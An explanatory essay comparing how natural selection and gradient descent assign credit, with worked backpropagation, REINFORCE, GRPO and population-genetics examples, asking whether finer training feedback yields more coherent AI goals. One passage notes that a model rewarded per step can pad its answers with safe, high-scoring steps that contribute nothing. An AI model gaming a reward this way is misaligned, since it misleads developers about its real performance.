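# Credit assignment in natural selection and gradient descent, and what it predicts about the coherence of goals

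## The question and the terms it needs

Natural selection and gradient descent both improve a system through many small changes, without a designer who works out the result in advance. Natural selection produced the brains of animals, including humans. Gradient descent produces neural networks, the programs behind modern AI systems. Both depend on feedback about success, but the feedback in gradient descent is much more detailed. Selection depends on one fact about a whole organism, the number of offspring it leaves. Gradient descent uses a separate number for each adjustable part of the network, which measures how a small change in that part would affect the network's error.

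Human goals conflict with one another and shift over time. For *Self-Regulatory Strategy Use, Efficacy, and Strategy-Situation-Fit in Self-Control Conflicts* (2023), Wenzel, Bürgler and colleagues sent questionnaires to the phones of 716 people in Germany, mostly young adults, eight times a day for about ten days. In 33.9% of the 41,461 reports, respondents had felt a conflict within the past hour between what they wanted to do and what they thought they should do. The most common kind was having to start something unpleasant. In a 2023 essay, the machine-learning researcher Jascha Sohl-Dickstein called humans a "hot mess", meaning that their goals are inconsistent and they often sabotage themselves.

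One possible explanation is that the feedback that shaped human brains was too coarse to resolve such conflicts. If so, AI systems might end up with more unified goals than people have, because their training uses much finer feedback. Or finer feedback might only bring a system's behaviour closer to what its training data reward.

### Fitness, loss and reward

An organism's fitness is, roughly, its expected number of surviving offspring compared with others in its population. Inherited traits that raise fitness become more common over generations. Biologists use fitness as a convenient summary, and evolution does not strictly maximize anything. Sohl-Dickstein gives the example of the peacock's tail, which helps one male outbreed another while lowering the fitness of the species as a whole.

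A neural network is a program that does simple arithmetic in many layers. Each layer multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable numbers called parameters, adds up the results, applies a simple function and passes the output on. Llama 3.1 405B, a language model Meta released in 2024, has 405 billion parameters in 126 layers.

The loss is a single number that measures how wrong the network's output is. A language model assigns a probability to every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next, and its loss on that token is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the one that actually came. A probability of 0.5 costs 0.69, and a probability of 0.01 costs 4.6. The gradient is the list that gives, for each parameter, how fast the loss would change if that parameter changed slightly. If the entry for one parameter is +2, raising the parameter by 0.001 raises the loss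 by about 0.002, so training should lower it. Gradient descent applies this to all the parameters at once, over and over:

new value = old value − (step size × gradient entry)

In pretraining, the first stage of making a language model, the network predicts each token in a very large amount of text from the ones before it. Reinforcement learning usually comes afterwards. Pignatelli, Ferret and colleagues (2023), in *A Survey of Temporal Credit Assignment in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, describe it as learning by interaction, in which a program (the agent) takes actions in an environment, may receive a reward after each one, and must learn a rule of behaviour (the policy) that maximises the expected sum of rewards. One complete run is an episode. Much current training of language models uses an outcome reward, a single score at the end of the task with no scores for individual steps. A typical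 example is 1 for a correct final answer and 0 for a wrong one.

### Credit assignment and its two scales

Abram Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* (2019) defines credit assignment as "the problem of turning feedback into strategy improvements", where the strategy is made of interacting pieces and the feedback shows how well a task is going. A firm that has lost money faces this problem, because the total loss does not show whether the fault lies in sales, production costs or the product.

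Feedback can go to the parts of a system or to the system as a whole. Managers promote and dismiss individual employees, whereas customers can only take their business to another firm. Demski uses this comparison to explain an old split in AI research over classifier systems, which are programs made of many if-then rules. John Holland, who invented them in the 1970s, wanted each rule to earn its own credit, passed back from the rules it had helped to activate. Other researchers evolved whole sets of rules, keeping or discarding each set as a unit. Holland's method could still credit the wrong rules, because a rule could gain credit by activating useful rules while contributing nothing itself. This flaw proved hard to fix.

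Pignatelli and colleagues trace the credit assignment problem to the AI pioneer Marvin Minsky, who pointed out in 1961 that a single success rests on a vast number of internal decisions. They distinguish temporal credit assignment, the problem of determining which past action deserves the credit, from structural credit assignment, the problem of determining which parameter deserves it. *The Forward-Backward Disconnect* (2026) makes the same distinction but calls the structural side "spatial". *Time-Scaling Is What Agents Need Now* (2026) gives a standard method for each. Backpropagation, the algorithm that computes gradients, is used for structural credit assignment. Temporal-difference learning, which corrects a forecast of future reward by comparing one time step with the next, is used for temporal credit assignment.

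Feedback therefore has both structural granularity, which is how small a part of the system receives its own feedback, and temporal granularity, which is how short a stretch of behaviour receives its own feedback.

| Process | Smallest part with its own feedback | Shortest stretch of behaviour with its own feedback |
|---|---|---|
| Natural selection | The whole organism | A lifetime |
| Next-word pretraining | One parameter | One predicted token |
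| Outcome-reward training | One parameter | One whole attempt at a task |

Selection does act on the parts of an organism, but indirectly. Moriarty, Schultz and Grefenstette (1999), in *Evolutionary Algorithms for Reinforcement Learning*, give a toy example in which an agent moves across a grid and an evolutionary algorithm scores only complete sequences of moves. One move appeared in the low-scoring sequences and never in the high-scoring ones, so selection against the low-scoring sequences was also selection against the move. In nature this works only for effects above the noise floor, the size below which chance differences in survival and breeding hide an improvement. The "lifetime" in the table is also an approximation. Demski points out that parents and grandparents can raise the success of their descendants in ways that reduce their own number of offspring, and a count made at death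 would miss this benefit.

Pretraining has the finest feedback on both scales. Every token has its own loss, and the text supplies the right answer. Demski says that a system learning to predict gets its gradients "for free". Learning to act is harder, because the agent sees the results only of the actions it takes.

Outcome-reward training assigns credit finely across parameters but coarsely across the steps of an attempt. Each parameter gets its own adjustment, but that adjustment is based on a score for the whole attempt. According to Zhang (2026), in *From Reasoning to Agentic*, an attempt at a reasoning problem runs from about 500 tokens to more than 30,000, and tasks in which a model uses tools over many turns routinely take 100,000 to 500,000 or more. In one software-engineering set-up, the average was about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. When such an attempt fails, a bad tool call on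 the third turn gets the same penalty as each of the dozens of sound actions after it. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) reports that most methods for language models send the same signal to every token, whatever that token contributed. One exception is the widely used algorithm PPO, which estimates a separate value for each token. Zhang also counts 56 methods, published between January 2024 and July 2026, whose main purpose is to divide the credit better.

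### Fit, coherence and unity

The training distribution is the set of situations a system trains on, together with how often each occurs. A system's fit to this distribution is its average score across those situations, weighted by frequency. A situation that makes up a tenth of the training data gets a tenth of the weight, and one that never occurs doesn't affect the average.

Goal coherence is the degree to which a system's choices across situations fit a single ranking of outcomes. A system that picks A over B, B over C and C over A is incoherent, because no ranking fits all three choices.

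Internal unity is the degree to which one shared mechanism produces a system's choices, as opposed to many contextual rules, which are learned tendencies active only in the kind of situation that trained them. Unity and coherence often go together, but neither guarantees the other. Suppose a program chooses between flats by taking whichever is better on at least two of rent, size and location. Flat A scores 3, 2 and 1 on these, flat B scores 2, 1 and 3, and flat C scores 1, 3 and 2. The program prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, so its preferences are circular even though its mechanism is perfectly unified. Conversely, a thousand separate rules could happen to agree on one ranking.

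Alignment, which none of these terms covers, is whether a system's goals match what people want from it. A chess program trained on a reward with the wrong sign, so that it plays skilfully to lose, is coherent but misaligned. Sohl-Dickstein separates systems that narrowly pursue a wrong goal from systems that pursue no consistent goal, and regards both as misaligned. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) measure the same contrast by splitting a model's errors into a consistent part and a random part. *Moral Competence Before Moral Content* (2026) treats coherence as the prior matter, because a system has to give reasonably stable verdicts before anyone can ask whether they match human norms, and rewording a question without changing its meaning can be enough to change a language model's answer.

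### A rock, a table and two robots

Under a loose definition of coherence, even a rock is coherent, because we can construct a ranking that gives 1 to whatever the rock in fact causes and 0 to everything else. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior* points out that every object in the universe perfectly maximizes a ranking of this kind. The comment answers an essay by the AI safety researcher Rohin Shah, who used the same fact to argue that coherence alone does not make a system goal-directed. The research group AI Impacts agrees in *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* that any history of behaviour is consistent with coherence in this loose sense. Even a creature that merely twitches would qualify, an example the group discusses in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*.

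Restricting what the ranking may cover avoids this problem. *A Simple Toy Coherence Theorem* assigns values only to the final state and sets the reward for every earlier step to zero, so some behaviour can count as incoherent. Suppose a robot can reach the kitchen or the garden equally easily from either of two rooms. It goes to the kitchen from the first room and to the garden from the second. If only its final location has value, no strict ranking of kitchen and garden fits both choices. If particular steps can also earn rewards, such as leaving the second room by the garden door, the robot's behaviour is optimal for some choice of rewards. The same is then true of any behaviour, so calling the robot coherent tells us nothing about it.

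Goal coherence should therefore mean consistency over outcomes in a system that has alternatives to choose between. A rock has no alternatives, so it gets no coherence score. A further safeguard is to settle the ranking on one set of choices and check it on another. Earlier work found that a numerical ranking could represent a language model's choices among a fixed set of statements, but *Incoherent Values?* (2026) treats the check on other choices as the true test. It uses ladders of statements in rising tiers and compares each tier with the same 30 other statements. If the model's values are coherent, it should choose statements from higher tiers over those 30 more often.

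A lookup table that stores the best action for every situation in training has a perfect fit. Within training, its choices serve one ranking as well as any system's could. But it has almost no internal unity, since each entry is separate and changing one leaves the others as they were. It also has no action stored for a situation without an entry. Real networks cannot work this way once situations have many features, because the number of entries grows exponentially. Situations that differ in only 30 yes-or-no features already need more than a billion. A network could still resemble a table more than a planner, with many rules that each cover a group of similar situations.

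Two warehouse robots can behave identically and get identical scores throughout training while choosing routes by different mechanisms. The first estimates the delivery time of every available route and takes the fastest. The second has a separate learned rule for each aisle, and in the training warehouse those rules always pick the fastest route too. If a new shelf later blocks the fourth aisle, the first robot works out another route, while the second applies its rule for that aisle and drives up to the shelf. Even the first robot's training record doesn't establish its goal, because if the fastest route was always the shortest too, a robot that minimized distance would have behaved the same way.

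An observer with only the training record cannot tell such systems apart. The same difficulty arises in research on language-model agents. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* (2026) reviews findings that goal-directedness is measurably distinct from performance, and proofs that there are limits to what behaviour can reveal about an agent's goals, particularly when conditions differ from those in training. To learn more about a system's goals, researchers can test it in new situations or examine its internal workings.

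### The argument and its rival

The argument that gradient descent should produce more unified goals than natural selection did has four premises:

1. Gradient descent assigns credit more finely than natural selection.
2. Finer credit removes costly internal conflict.
3. Conflict between goals is costly in training.
4. Unity gained in training persists outside it.

If all four hold, AI systems trained by gradient descent should have more unified goals than evolved animals do.

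The difference in fineness is clearest in the amount of information each process handles. *Deep Differences Between AIs and Evolved Species* (2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, compares the two. Everything that selection built into humans had to fit into about 3 billion DNA bases, or some 750 megabytes, and selection could add only a handful of bits per generation. Gradient descent computes a separate correction for each of billions or trillions of parameters every time the network processes a new batch of text. It is also finer in time, since even an attempt of 500,000 tokens is very short compared with a life. There is dispute over whether selection is the right process to compare with gradient descent. In reply to a question that CuriousApe11 posed in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent* (2023), the researcher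 Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, which then operates within each lifetime.

Whether fine-grained credit reduces conflict depends on how training handles a clash. Suppose a coding assistant has learned two contextual rules. One cuts testing short when the user mentions a deadline, and the other adds tests when the code handles money. A request for urgent work on a payment system activates both, the assistant only half-tests the program, and the attempt earns no reward. The resulting gradient has entries for the parameters behind both rules. After enough such failures, one rule stops applying in these cases, or a single mechanism that weighs time against risk replaces both. In an animal, an inherited clash of the same size would be one small disadvantage among the many other causes of success and failure in its lifetime.

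All of this assumes that the two rules are active in the same training situations and that their disagreement lowers the score. If no training task ever combined a deadline with a payment system, the rules could contradict each other without lowering the score.

People also use AI systems in situations unlike those they were trained in, so the argument needs its last premise, that a mechanism that unified a system's choices in training still governs them in new situations. Sohl-Dickstein observes that the pretraining objective is unlike almost everything people later ask language models to do. *Incoherent Values?* describes coherent values as a probable precondition for trusting autonomous agents beyond their training distribution.

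The rival conclusion is that gradient descent does assign credit more finely, but that this improves only the fit. Feedback for every parameter can refine a thousand contextual rules as readily as it can merge them, and if each rule gives the right answer where it applies, the loss is as low as it would be with a single mechanism. Yudkowsky and Soares give one reason to expect many rules. Natural selection had to work through a small genome, so it strongly favoured simple solutions, whereas gradient descent, in their account, can store enormous numbers of separate patterns. They offer what they call a "wild guess" that Llama 3.1 405B consists largely of relatively shallow memorized patterns, though with a good deal of overlap and coherence among them. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, another supplement to the book, they think it fairly likely that a superintelligence built by gradient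 descent would pass through a stage of having many shallow drives, like a squirrel's, and inherit messy goals from it.

Both conclusions predict good scores in training. They differ on what a system will do in situations unlike any it trained on, and on whether researchers who look inside it will find one mechanism or many.

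## How gradient descent assigns credit

Each update in gradient descent requires the whole gradient, which has one entry for each parameter. Backpropagation computes every entry with one run forwards through the network and one pass backwards, which together take a few times as much computation as a single run. Finding the entries by nudging each parameter in turn and running the network again would take 405 billion runs per update for Llama 3.1 405B.

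### Backpropagation on two weights

A network with two weights (parameters that multiply their input) is enough to show the method. The network multiplies its input x by w1 to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by w2 to get the output y:

h = w1 · x
y = w2 · h

Let x = 1, w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, and let the correct output be 2. Running the network forwards gives h = 0.5 and y = 1. The loss is half the squared error, ½(y − 2)², which is 0.5.

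The backward pass starts at the loss and works towards the input, using the chain rule of calculus to multiply the effects along each chain.

1. The derivative of the loss with respect to y is y − 2, which is −1. Raising y slightly lowers the loss by about the same amount.
2. Raising w2 raises y by h = 0.5 times as much. The gradient for w2 is therefore −1 × 0.5 = −0.5.
3. Raising h raises y by w2 = 2 times as much, so the derivative with respect to h is −1 × 2 = −2.
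4. Raising w1 raises h by x = 1 times as much, so the gradient for w1 is −2 × 1 = −2.

The gradient calculation for w1 reuses the derivative for h. Backpropagation repeats this at every layer of a deep network. It uses the derivatives from the layer above to compute the gradients of the layer's parameters and the derivatives it passes to the layer below.

With a step size of 0.1, w1 rises to 0.7 and w2 to 2.05. The output becomes 1.435 and the loss falls to about 0.16. Extrapolating from the gradients gives a larger fall, to 0.075, because the gradients are exact only for very small changes and raising y reduces the loss less as y gets closer to 2. With a step size of 0.01, the predicted fall is only about 2% too large.

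The gradient for w1 is four times the gradient for w2, because w2 doubles the effect of any change in w1, while h halves the effect of any change in w2. Each weight's credit thus depends on the rest of the network. Demski's *The Credit Assignment Problem* describes backpropagation as the correct version of what Holland attempted with his if-then rules. Those rules could gain credit while contributing nothing, whereas backpropagation gives a gradient of zero to any weight that has no effect on the output. Natural selection on the same network would depend only on the total loss of 0.5.

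### Batches and noise

A single example is a poor guide to the rest of the data, so training averages the gradient over a batch of examples before each update. Suppose every example has x = 1, and half have a target of 3 while the other half have a target of 1. At the starting weights, the gradient for w1 is −4 on an example with target 3 and 0 on an example with target 1. The average over all the data is −2, which differs from the gradient on any single example.

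Gradient noise is the difference between a batch's gradient and the average gradient over all the data. In this case, a single example's gradient has a standard deviation of 2. Averaging over n independent examples divides that by the square root of n, so halving the noise takes four times as many examples. The standard deviation is 0.2 for a batch of 100 and 0.02 for a batch of 10,000.

Large language models are trained with very large batches. According to *DeepSeek-V4* (2026), the technical report on the Chinese company DeepSeek's model family, the largest model has 1.6 trillion parameters and was trained on 33 trillion tokens in batches of up to 94.4 million. At the full batch size, that is about 350,000 updates. If the tokens in a batch were independent, averaging their gradients would cut the noise nearly 10,000-fold relative to a single token's gradient, but tokens from the same document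 are related, so the real reduction is smaller.

Even when the small network's output reaches 2 and the average gradient is zero, individual examples still push the output up or down, so the weights jitter around their best values. Smaller steps reduce the jitter, which is one reason DeepSeek cut the step size to a tenth by the end of pretraining. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* (2026), a self-described speculative essay, notes that the loss often drops sharply when trainers suddenly reduce the step size after a long run. It explains the drop by proposing that the ratio of signal to noise sets a "resolution", and that a network cannot learn finer features until the ratio improves. If that is right, gradient descent has a noise floor of its own, although trainers can lower it with bigger batches and smaller steps.

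### Directions with almost no signal

The loss has zero slope along some combined changes to a network's weights. If w1 rises by 0.01 and w2 falls by 0.04, the output of the small network goes from 1 to 0.9996, because the two effects almost exactly cancel. Any two weights whose product is 2, such as 1 and 2 or 4 and 0.5, give the right answer. The loss is zero for all of these pairs, so gradient descent doesn't move the weights from one pair to another.

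Similarly, if two mechanisms produce identical outputs on every training example, as the two warehouse robots did, the loss cannot favour either. Other features of training may favour one of them. For example, weight decay, which DeepSeek also used, shrinks every weight slightly at each update. In the small network, it would favour making both weights about 1.41, because that pair has the smallest sum of squares among pairs that multiply to 2. The loss alone does not determine whether such pressures favour one shared mechanism over many separate rules.

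A gradient can also be tiny because a parameter rarely matters. If a rule affects only one training example in a million, the gradient from that example has a weight of one millionth in the average. A conflict between two rules that arises in one task in a million therefore creates a millionth as much pressure as a conflict that arises in every task and raises the loss by the same amount each time. A parameter can also have no effect on the output. If w2 were 0, the gradient for w1 would be 0 too, however wrong the answer was.

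### From predicting words to earning rewards

People often describe the feedback in gradient descent as dense, and this fits pretraining well. At each position in a text, the network produces a score for every token in its vocabulary, which it converts into probabilities. If it gave the correct token a probability of 0.2, the gradient pushes that token's score up with a strength of 0.8 and every other token's score down with a strength equal to the probability it was given. Each token of text therefore corrects the network's estimates for the whole vocabulary.

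Reinforcement learning has no such answer key. The reward might come from a program that runs some tests and returns 1 or 0, and backpropagation cannot pass through that program to the network. Policy gradient methods instead differentiate the probabilities of the model's own actions, which depend smoothly on its parameters.

Let p(τ) be the probability that the model produces a particular episode τ, and let R(τ) be the reward for that episode. The expected reward J adds up the rewards of all possible episodes, weighted by their probabilities:

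J = Σ p(τ) · R(τ)

The reward for a given episode is fixed, so changing the parameters changes only the probabilities. Writing ∇ for "the gradient of":

∇J = Σ ∇p(τ) · R(τ)

Nobody can run every possible episode. But calculus gives ∇p = p · ∇log p, which turns the sum into an average that a sample of episodes can estimate:

∇J = average of R(τ) · ∇log p(τ)

The probability of an episode is the product of the probabilities of its actions, together with the environment's responses, which do not depend on the model's parameters. The logarithm of a product is a sum, so

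∇J = average of R · (∇log π(a₁) + ∇log π(a₂) + … + ∇log π(a_T))

where π(a_t) is the probability that the model gave to the action it took at step t. For a language model, each token it writes is an action. This is the REINFORCE algorithm, the simplest policy-gradient method, and Zhang calls its credit assignment the crudest of all.

Each term in the brackets is a complete gradient, with an entry for every parameter, and backpropagation computes it just as in pretraining. The reward R is a single number outside the brackets that multiplies every step's gradient equally.

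For example, suppose an agent chooses a tool (search or calculator) and then a greeting (formal or casual), with even odds each time. One parameter makes search more likely and another makes a formal greeting more likely. The agent gets a reward of 1 if it chose search, and the greeting makes no difference. The four equally likely episodes give these updates:

| Tool | Greeting | Reward | Push on tool parameter | Push on greeting parameter |
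|---|---|---|---|---|
| Search | Formal | 1 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Search | Casual | 1 | +0.5 | −0.5 |
| Calculator | Formal | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Calculator | Casual | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Average | | 0.5 | +0.25 | 0 |

Every successful episode credits the greeting as strongly as the tool. The average update is still correct, because formal and casual greetings are equally common among the successes and their effects cancel. Demski likewise argues that, for policy gradients in general, rewarding every earlier action adds noise that cancels out over time. This depends on the agent repeatedly facing the same kind of situation.

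Subtracting a baseline, such as the average reward, reduces the noise without changing the average update. With a baseline of 0.5, successes count as +0.5 and failures as −0.5. The tool parameter then gets the same push of +0.25 in all four episodes, while the greeting parameter still gets +0.25 or −0.25 at random.

In GRPO, a widely used algorithm, the model makes several attempts at the same task, and their average reward is the baseline. If two attempts out of eight succeed, the average is 0.25, so every token in the successful attempts gets a credit of +0.75 and every token in the failed ones gets −0.25. The usual version, which *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) sets out, also divides these credits by the standard deviation of the group's rewards. If all eight attempts succeed or all eight fail, every credit is zero and the task contributes nothing to the update.

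*FlashREINFORCE* (Hu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) uses one attempt per task instead of repeated attempts, and takes the average over a batch of different tasks as the baseline. When every token in the batch had equal weight, long failures outweighed shorter successes, and the model's responses grew until 45.3% of them hit the length limit. Averaging within each attempt first, so that long and short attempts counted equally, prevented this.

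### Information per word and per episode

The difference can be measured in bits, the unit of information theory. A fair coin toss carries one bit, and so does a pass-or-fail result when both outcomes are equally likely. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, 2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, estimates that a token of text carries at most 16 bits at the start of pretraining. This limit follows from vocabularies of 50,000 to 100,000 tokens, since picking one item out of 65,536 takes 16 bits. Later in training, the model can already predict most of the text, so a token adds only about 3 bits.

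A pass-or-fail reward provides at most one bit of information per episode. For an episode of 10,000 tokens, that is at most 0.0001 bits per token, which is smaller than 3 bits per token by a factor of at least 30,000. For an episode of a million tokens, which is Ord's guess for long software tasks, the factor is at least 3 million.

*LoRA Without Regret* (Thinking Machines, 2025) puts the gap at a factor of roughly 1,000 for episodes of thousands of tokens. One of the paper's own runs used about 10,000 maths problems with 32 attempts at each, for a total of 320,000 bits. DeepSeek-R1-Zero, an early reasoning model, trained for 10,400 steps with 32 questions per step and 16 attempts per question, for a total of 5.3 million bits. Both totals are upper limits because they assume a full bit per attempt. A model that succeeds 10% of the time gets about 0.47 bits per attempt, and one that succeeds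 1% of the time gets about 0.08. *bits per sample*, an essay on the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's website, treats this as a separate problem from length, arguing that each reward takes far more computation to obtain and, for most of training, also carries far less information.

Thinking Machines tested whether a few parameters are enough to store the little information that reinforcement learning supplies. The researchers froze a Llama model with 8 billion parameters and trained only an add-on with 3 million. On maths problems with a reward for correct answers, this worked as well as training the whole model. In supervised training, where a written answer supplies a target for every token, small add-ons did worse than full training once the dataset was large enough. The result suggests that learning from an outcome reward can require far fewer than billions of separate derivatives.

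Even so, reinforcement learning has been very effective. *How Can LLM RL Work Despite Information Theoretic Inefficiency* argues that this is because most of the information in text is irrelevant to any particular task, while the single bit from an episode records whether the model succeeded at that task. The essay says that reinforcement learning can bring strong gains in as few as ten updates, and that it beats further training on transcripts of the model's own successes, even though that training has a target for every token. Ord accepts that the value of a bit depends on what it is about. But a few bits can only adjust a model that is already capable, and the essay also says that outcome rewards could not teach a network language from scratch.

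### Refining credit in time

One way to divide credit among the steps of an episode is to train a second network to estimate the value of each situation, meaning the reward the model can expect from then on. A step gets credit if it raises the estimate and blame if it lowers it. Suppose a coding agent starts a task with an estimated 60% chance of success. It opens the right file, and the estimate rises to 70%. It then deletes a test by mistake, the estimate drops to 20%, and the task eventually fails. The credits are +0.1 for opening the file, −0.5 for deleting the test and −0.2 for the rest. They add up to −0.6, the final reward of 0 minus the 0.6 expected at the start. This method is called temporal-difference learning, and many neuroscientists think dopamine carries a similar signal.

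This kind of credit depends on accurate value estimates. Hou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Single-Rollout Asynchronous Optimization for Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, found that a poor value network led to destructive updates of the main model. They trained their value network on a large amount of data beforehand, then updated it twice for every update of the main model. They also blended short-range and long-range credit, as most such methods do, with a setting that favored long-range credit. Leaving aside any other discount, a surprise at the very end of an attempt still counts at about half weight toward the first token's credit. So even a separate value for every token does not confine credit to single steps.

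Another approach scores the steps directly. Zhang describes an early method for mathematics, Math-Shepherd, which takes a partial solution, has a model finish it several times, and counts the latest step as correct if enough of the continuations reach the right answer. But if a model's reward is the sum of its step scores, the model can increase it by adding safe steps that score well and contribute nothing. Another method, PURE, therefore values a partial solution by the lowest score among the steps still to come.

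Both approaches are harder to use with agents. To replay an attempt from the middle, a trainer has to restore the files, web pages and servers as they were. Often there is also no way to tell whether a search query was good until its results come back. Zhang also proves that a trainer may not be able to tell from a log whether an action helped or hurt. If the log omits a condition that influenced both the action and the result, two opposite causal accounts can fit it.

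A stronger model can supply feedback for every token instead. In Thinking Machines' *On-Policy Distillation*, a small student model writes an answer and a larger teacher grades each token by how likely the teacher would have been to write it. In one example, the student treated a question as plain arithmetic and missed that ice cubes melt in a frying pan. The tokens that began the misleading lines of reasoning got the heaviest penalties. The final answer was wrong but got no penalty, because it followed predictably from what came before. The article also quotes results from the developers of the Qwen3 models. Reinforcement learning raised the score on a mathematics competition from 55.0% to 67.6% using 17,920 hours of processor time, while distillation raised it from 55.0% to 74.4% using 1,800 hours. The 1,800 hours don't include making the teacher. Distillation rewards agreement with the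 teacher even when the teacher is wrong.

### What developers use to train agents

*Demystifying Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Tool-Using Agents* (2026) describes GRPO and its variants as the dominant algorithms for training language-model agents, though researchers increasingly add intermediate rewards. According to *A First-Principles Derivation of LLM Policy Optimization* (2026), agent training keeps GRPO's update rule and often uses only one reward, given at the end. *TRACE* (2026) is one method that adds a reward for each turn.

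Learned value estimates are also used in practice. A method by Hou and colleagues helped train GLM-5.2, an open model with 750 billion parameters. In their tests on a smaller model, it solved 29.8% of a set of real software problems, compared with 27.0% for a stabilised version of GRPO and 23.0% before training. However, the two methods also used different numbers of attempts per task. In a more direct test, they replaced the value network with a running average of recent rewards, and results were clearly worse. Estimating values for whole steps also gave worse results than estimating them for single tokens.

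*Li²SAO* (2026) tested a lighter version of the same method that skips the value network's preliminary training. GRPO did better on single-turn reasoning and the value-based method did better on multi-turn agent tasks, as one would expect if finer credit matters more in longer attempts. But coarse credit remains competitive. Hu and colleagues compared their method with GRPO, both without a value network, on maths problems with a programming tool. Their method averaged 67.1% and GRPO averaged 60.3%.

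Some developers combine coarse and fine credit in one model. DeepSeek used GRPO to train separate specialists in areas such as mathematics and coding. The final model then learned from more than ten of them, with feedback on every token. This replaced the mixed reinforcement learning DeepSeek had used before. Xu, Sang and colleagues (2026) recommend a similar split in *Beyond GRPO and On-Policy Distillation*. They find that sparse rewards are most useful for models that can discover better behaviour, and that dense feedback from a teacher is better for passing that behaviour on to a smaller model.

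Premise 1, that gradient descent assigns credit more finely than natural selection, therefore holds for structure. Even REINFORCE computes a separate derivative for every parameter. For time, the premise holds fully in pretraining but only partly in reinforcement learning. An attempt in reinforcement learning is much shorter than a life, but the usual methods do not assign credit separately to its steps. When the coding assistant cuts testing short on a payment system and fails, the update penalizes that decision along with dozens of sensible ones. Updates single out the rule at fault only over many attempts, because the sensible decisions also occur in successful ones. This takes more attempts when the clash is rarer or the reward is noisier.

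## How natural selection assigns credit

Mutation and selection can improve the same two-weight network without computing a gradient. In this version, w1 and w2 are genes, and organisms with a lower loss leave more offspring. The parent has w1 = 0.5 and w2 = 2, so its output is 1 instead of the correct 2, and its loss is 0.5. One of its offspring has two mutations, which raise w1 by 0.1 and lower w2 by 0.1. Its output is 0.6 × 1.9 = 1.14, and its loss is 0.37.

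The mutant does better than its parent, so its descendants tend to take over. But only the mutation to w1 helped. On its own, it would have cut the loss to 0.32, while the mutation to w2 alone would have raised it to 0.55. Selection depends only on the combined result, so the harmful mutation spreads along with the helpful one. Backpropagation computes a separate gradient for each weight, −2 for w1 and −0.5 for w2, and gradient descent raises both.

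### Hitchhiking and recombination

Biologists call this hitchhiking. It happens because parents pass on chromosomes in long stretches that contain many genes. *The Population-Genetic Environment* (2021), a book chapter on what limits selection, explains that a strongly beneficial mutation can spread through the whole population and carry nearby variants with it, including mildly harmful ones. Most mutations are harmful, however, and a beneficial one that arises beside enough of them disappears with them unless something separates them first.

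Recombination does the separating. When an animal makes eggs or sperm, it mixes the chromosomes it got from its two parents, so its offspring can inherit one gene from a grandmother and the next from a grandfather. Suppose half of a population has the original pair of weights and half has the mutant pair. Recombination creates the two missing combinations, and if selection is slow enough, all four become about equally common before any of them takes over. Their losses are:

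| | w2 = 2 | w2 = 1.9 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| w1 = 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.55 | 0.53 |
| w1 = 0.6 | 0.32 | 0.37 | 0.34 |
| Average | 0.41 | 0.46 | |

On average, the mutation in w1 lowers the loss by 0.18 and the mutation in w2 raises it by 0.05, so the first now spreads while the second declines. Dividing each mutation's effect by the change it makes to the weight gives slopes of −1.8 for w1 and −0.5 for w2, close to the gradients from backpropagation.

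Sexual reproduction shuffles genes into new combinations, so each gene gets credit for its average effect across the combinations in which it occurs. The exceptions are a few genes that get into more than their share of eggs or sperm. Credit for a single gene emerges only from differences among many organisms, and it takes time because shuffling is gradual. If two genes occur together more often than chance would predict, that excess halves every generation when they are on different chromosomes, but takes about 69 generations to halve when they are neighbours that recombine in only 1% of eggs or sperm.

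An average can also hide an effect that depends on a particular combination of mutations. If two rare mutations help only when they occur together, recombination usually separates them before the pair can spread. Hledík, Barton and Tkačik (2022), in *Accumulation and maintenance of information in evolution*, note that recombination helps when a mutation is good or bad regardless of the others, but can hinder adaptation that depends on good combinations. Backpropagation, by contrast, computes each weight's gradient given the current values of all the other weights.

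### The noise floor

Chance also affects which mutations spread. In a simple model from *The Population-Genetic Environment*, a new mutation with no effect on fitness has a 36.8% chance of vanishing in the first generation because its only carrier leaves no copies of it. A mutation with a 10% fitness advantage, far larger than biologists usually find in nature, still has a 33.3% chance of vanishing then. Biologists call these random changes in a gene's frequency genetic drift.

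Drift is stronger in smaller populations. Biologists measure its strength by the effective population size, Ne, which is the size of an idealized population that would drift as much as the real one. In the idealized population, every adult has the same chance of contributing to each offspring. Ne is usually far below the actual headcount because some families are much larger than others, populations sometimes crash, and hitchhiking makes each gene's spread depend on its neighbours.

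A formula that the geneticist Motoo Kimura published in 1957 gives the probability that a mutation eventually spreads to the whole population. Let s be the change in fitness from one copy of the mutation. Animals have two copies of most genes, so an animal with two copies of the mutation has its fitness changed by 2s. Relative to a mutation with no effect, a new mutation's chance of spreading to everyone is approximately

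relative chance = 4Ne·s / (1 − e^(−4Ne·s))

An Ne of 10,000 is typical for vertebrates with small effective populations. At that size, if each copy of a mutation reduces fitness by 0.00001, 4Ne·s is −0.4 and the relative chance is 0.81, so the harmful mutation spreads to the whole population 81% as often as one with no effect. If each copy reduces fitness by 0.001, a hundred times as much, 4Ne·s is −40 and the relative chance is about 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶, so selection removes practically every such mutation.

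| Effect of each copy on fitness | Relative chance if harmful | Relative chance if beneficial |
|---|---|---|
| 0.00001 | 0.81 | 1.21 |
| 0.00005 | 0.31 | 2.31 |
| 0.0001 | 0.07 | 4.07 |
| 0.001 | 1.7 × 10⁻¹⁶ | 40 |

The usual benchmark for the noise floor is 1/(2Ne), here 0.00005, where selection and drift are equally strong. Drift takes over gradually, as the table shows, but well below this value the outcome is close to random. An inherited conflict between two drives that reduced an animal's offspring by one in 100,000 would fall below the floor.

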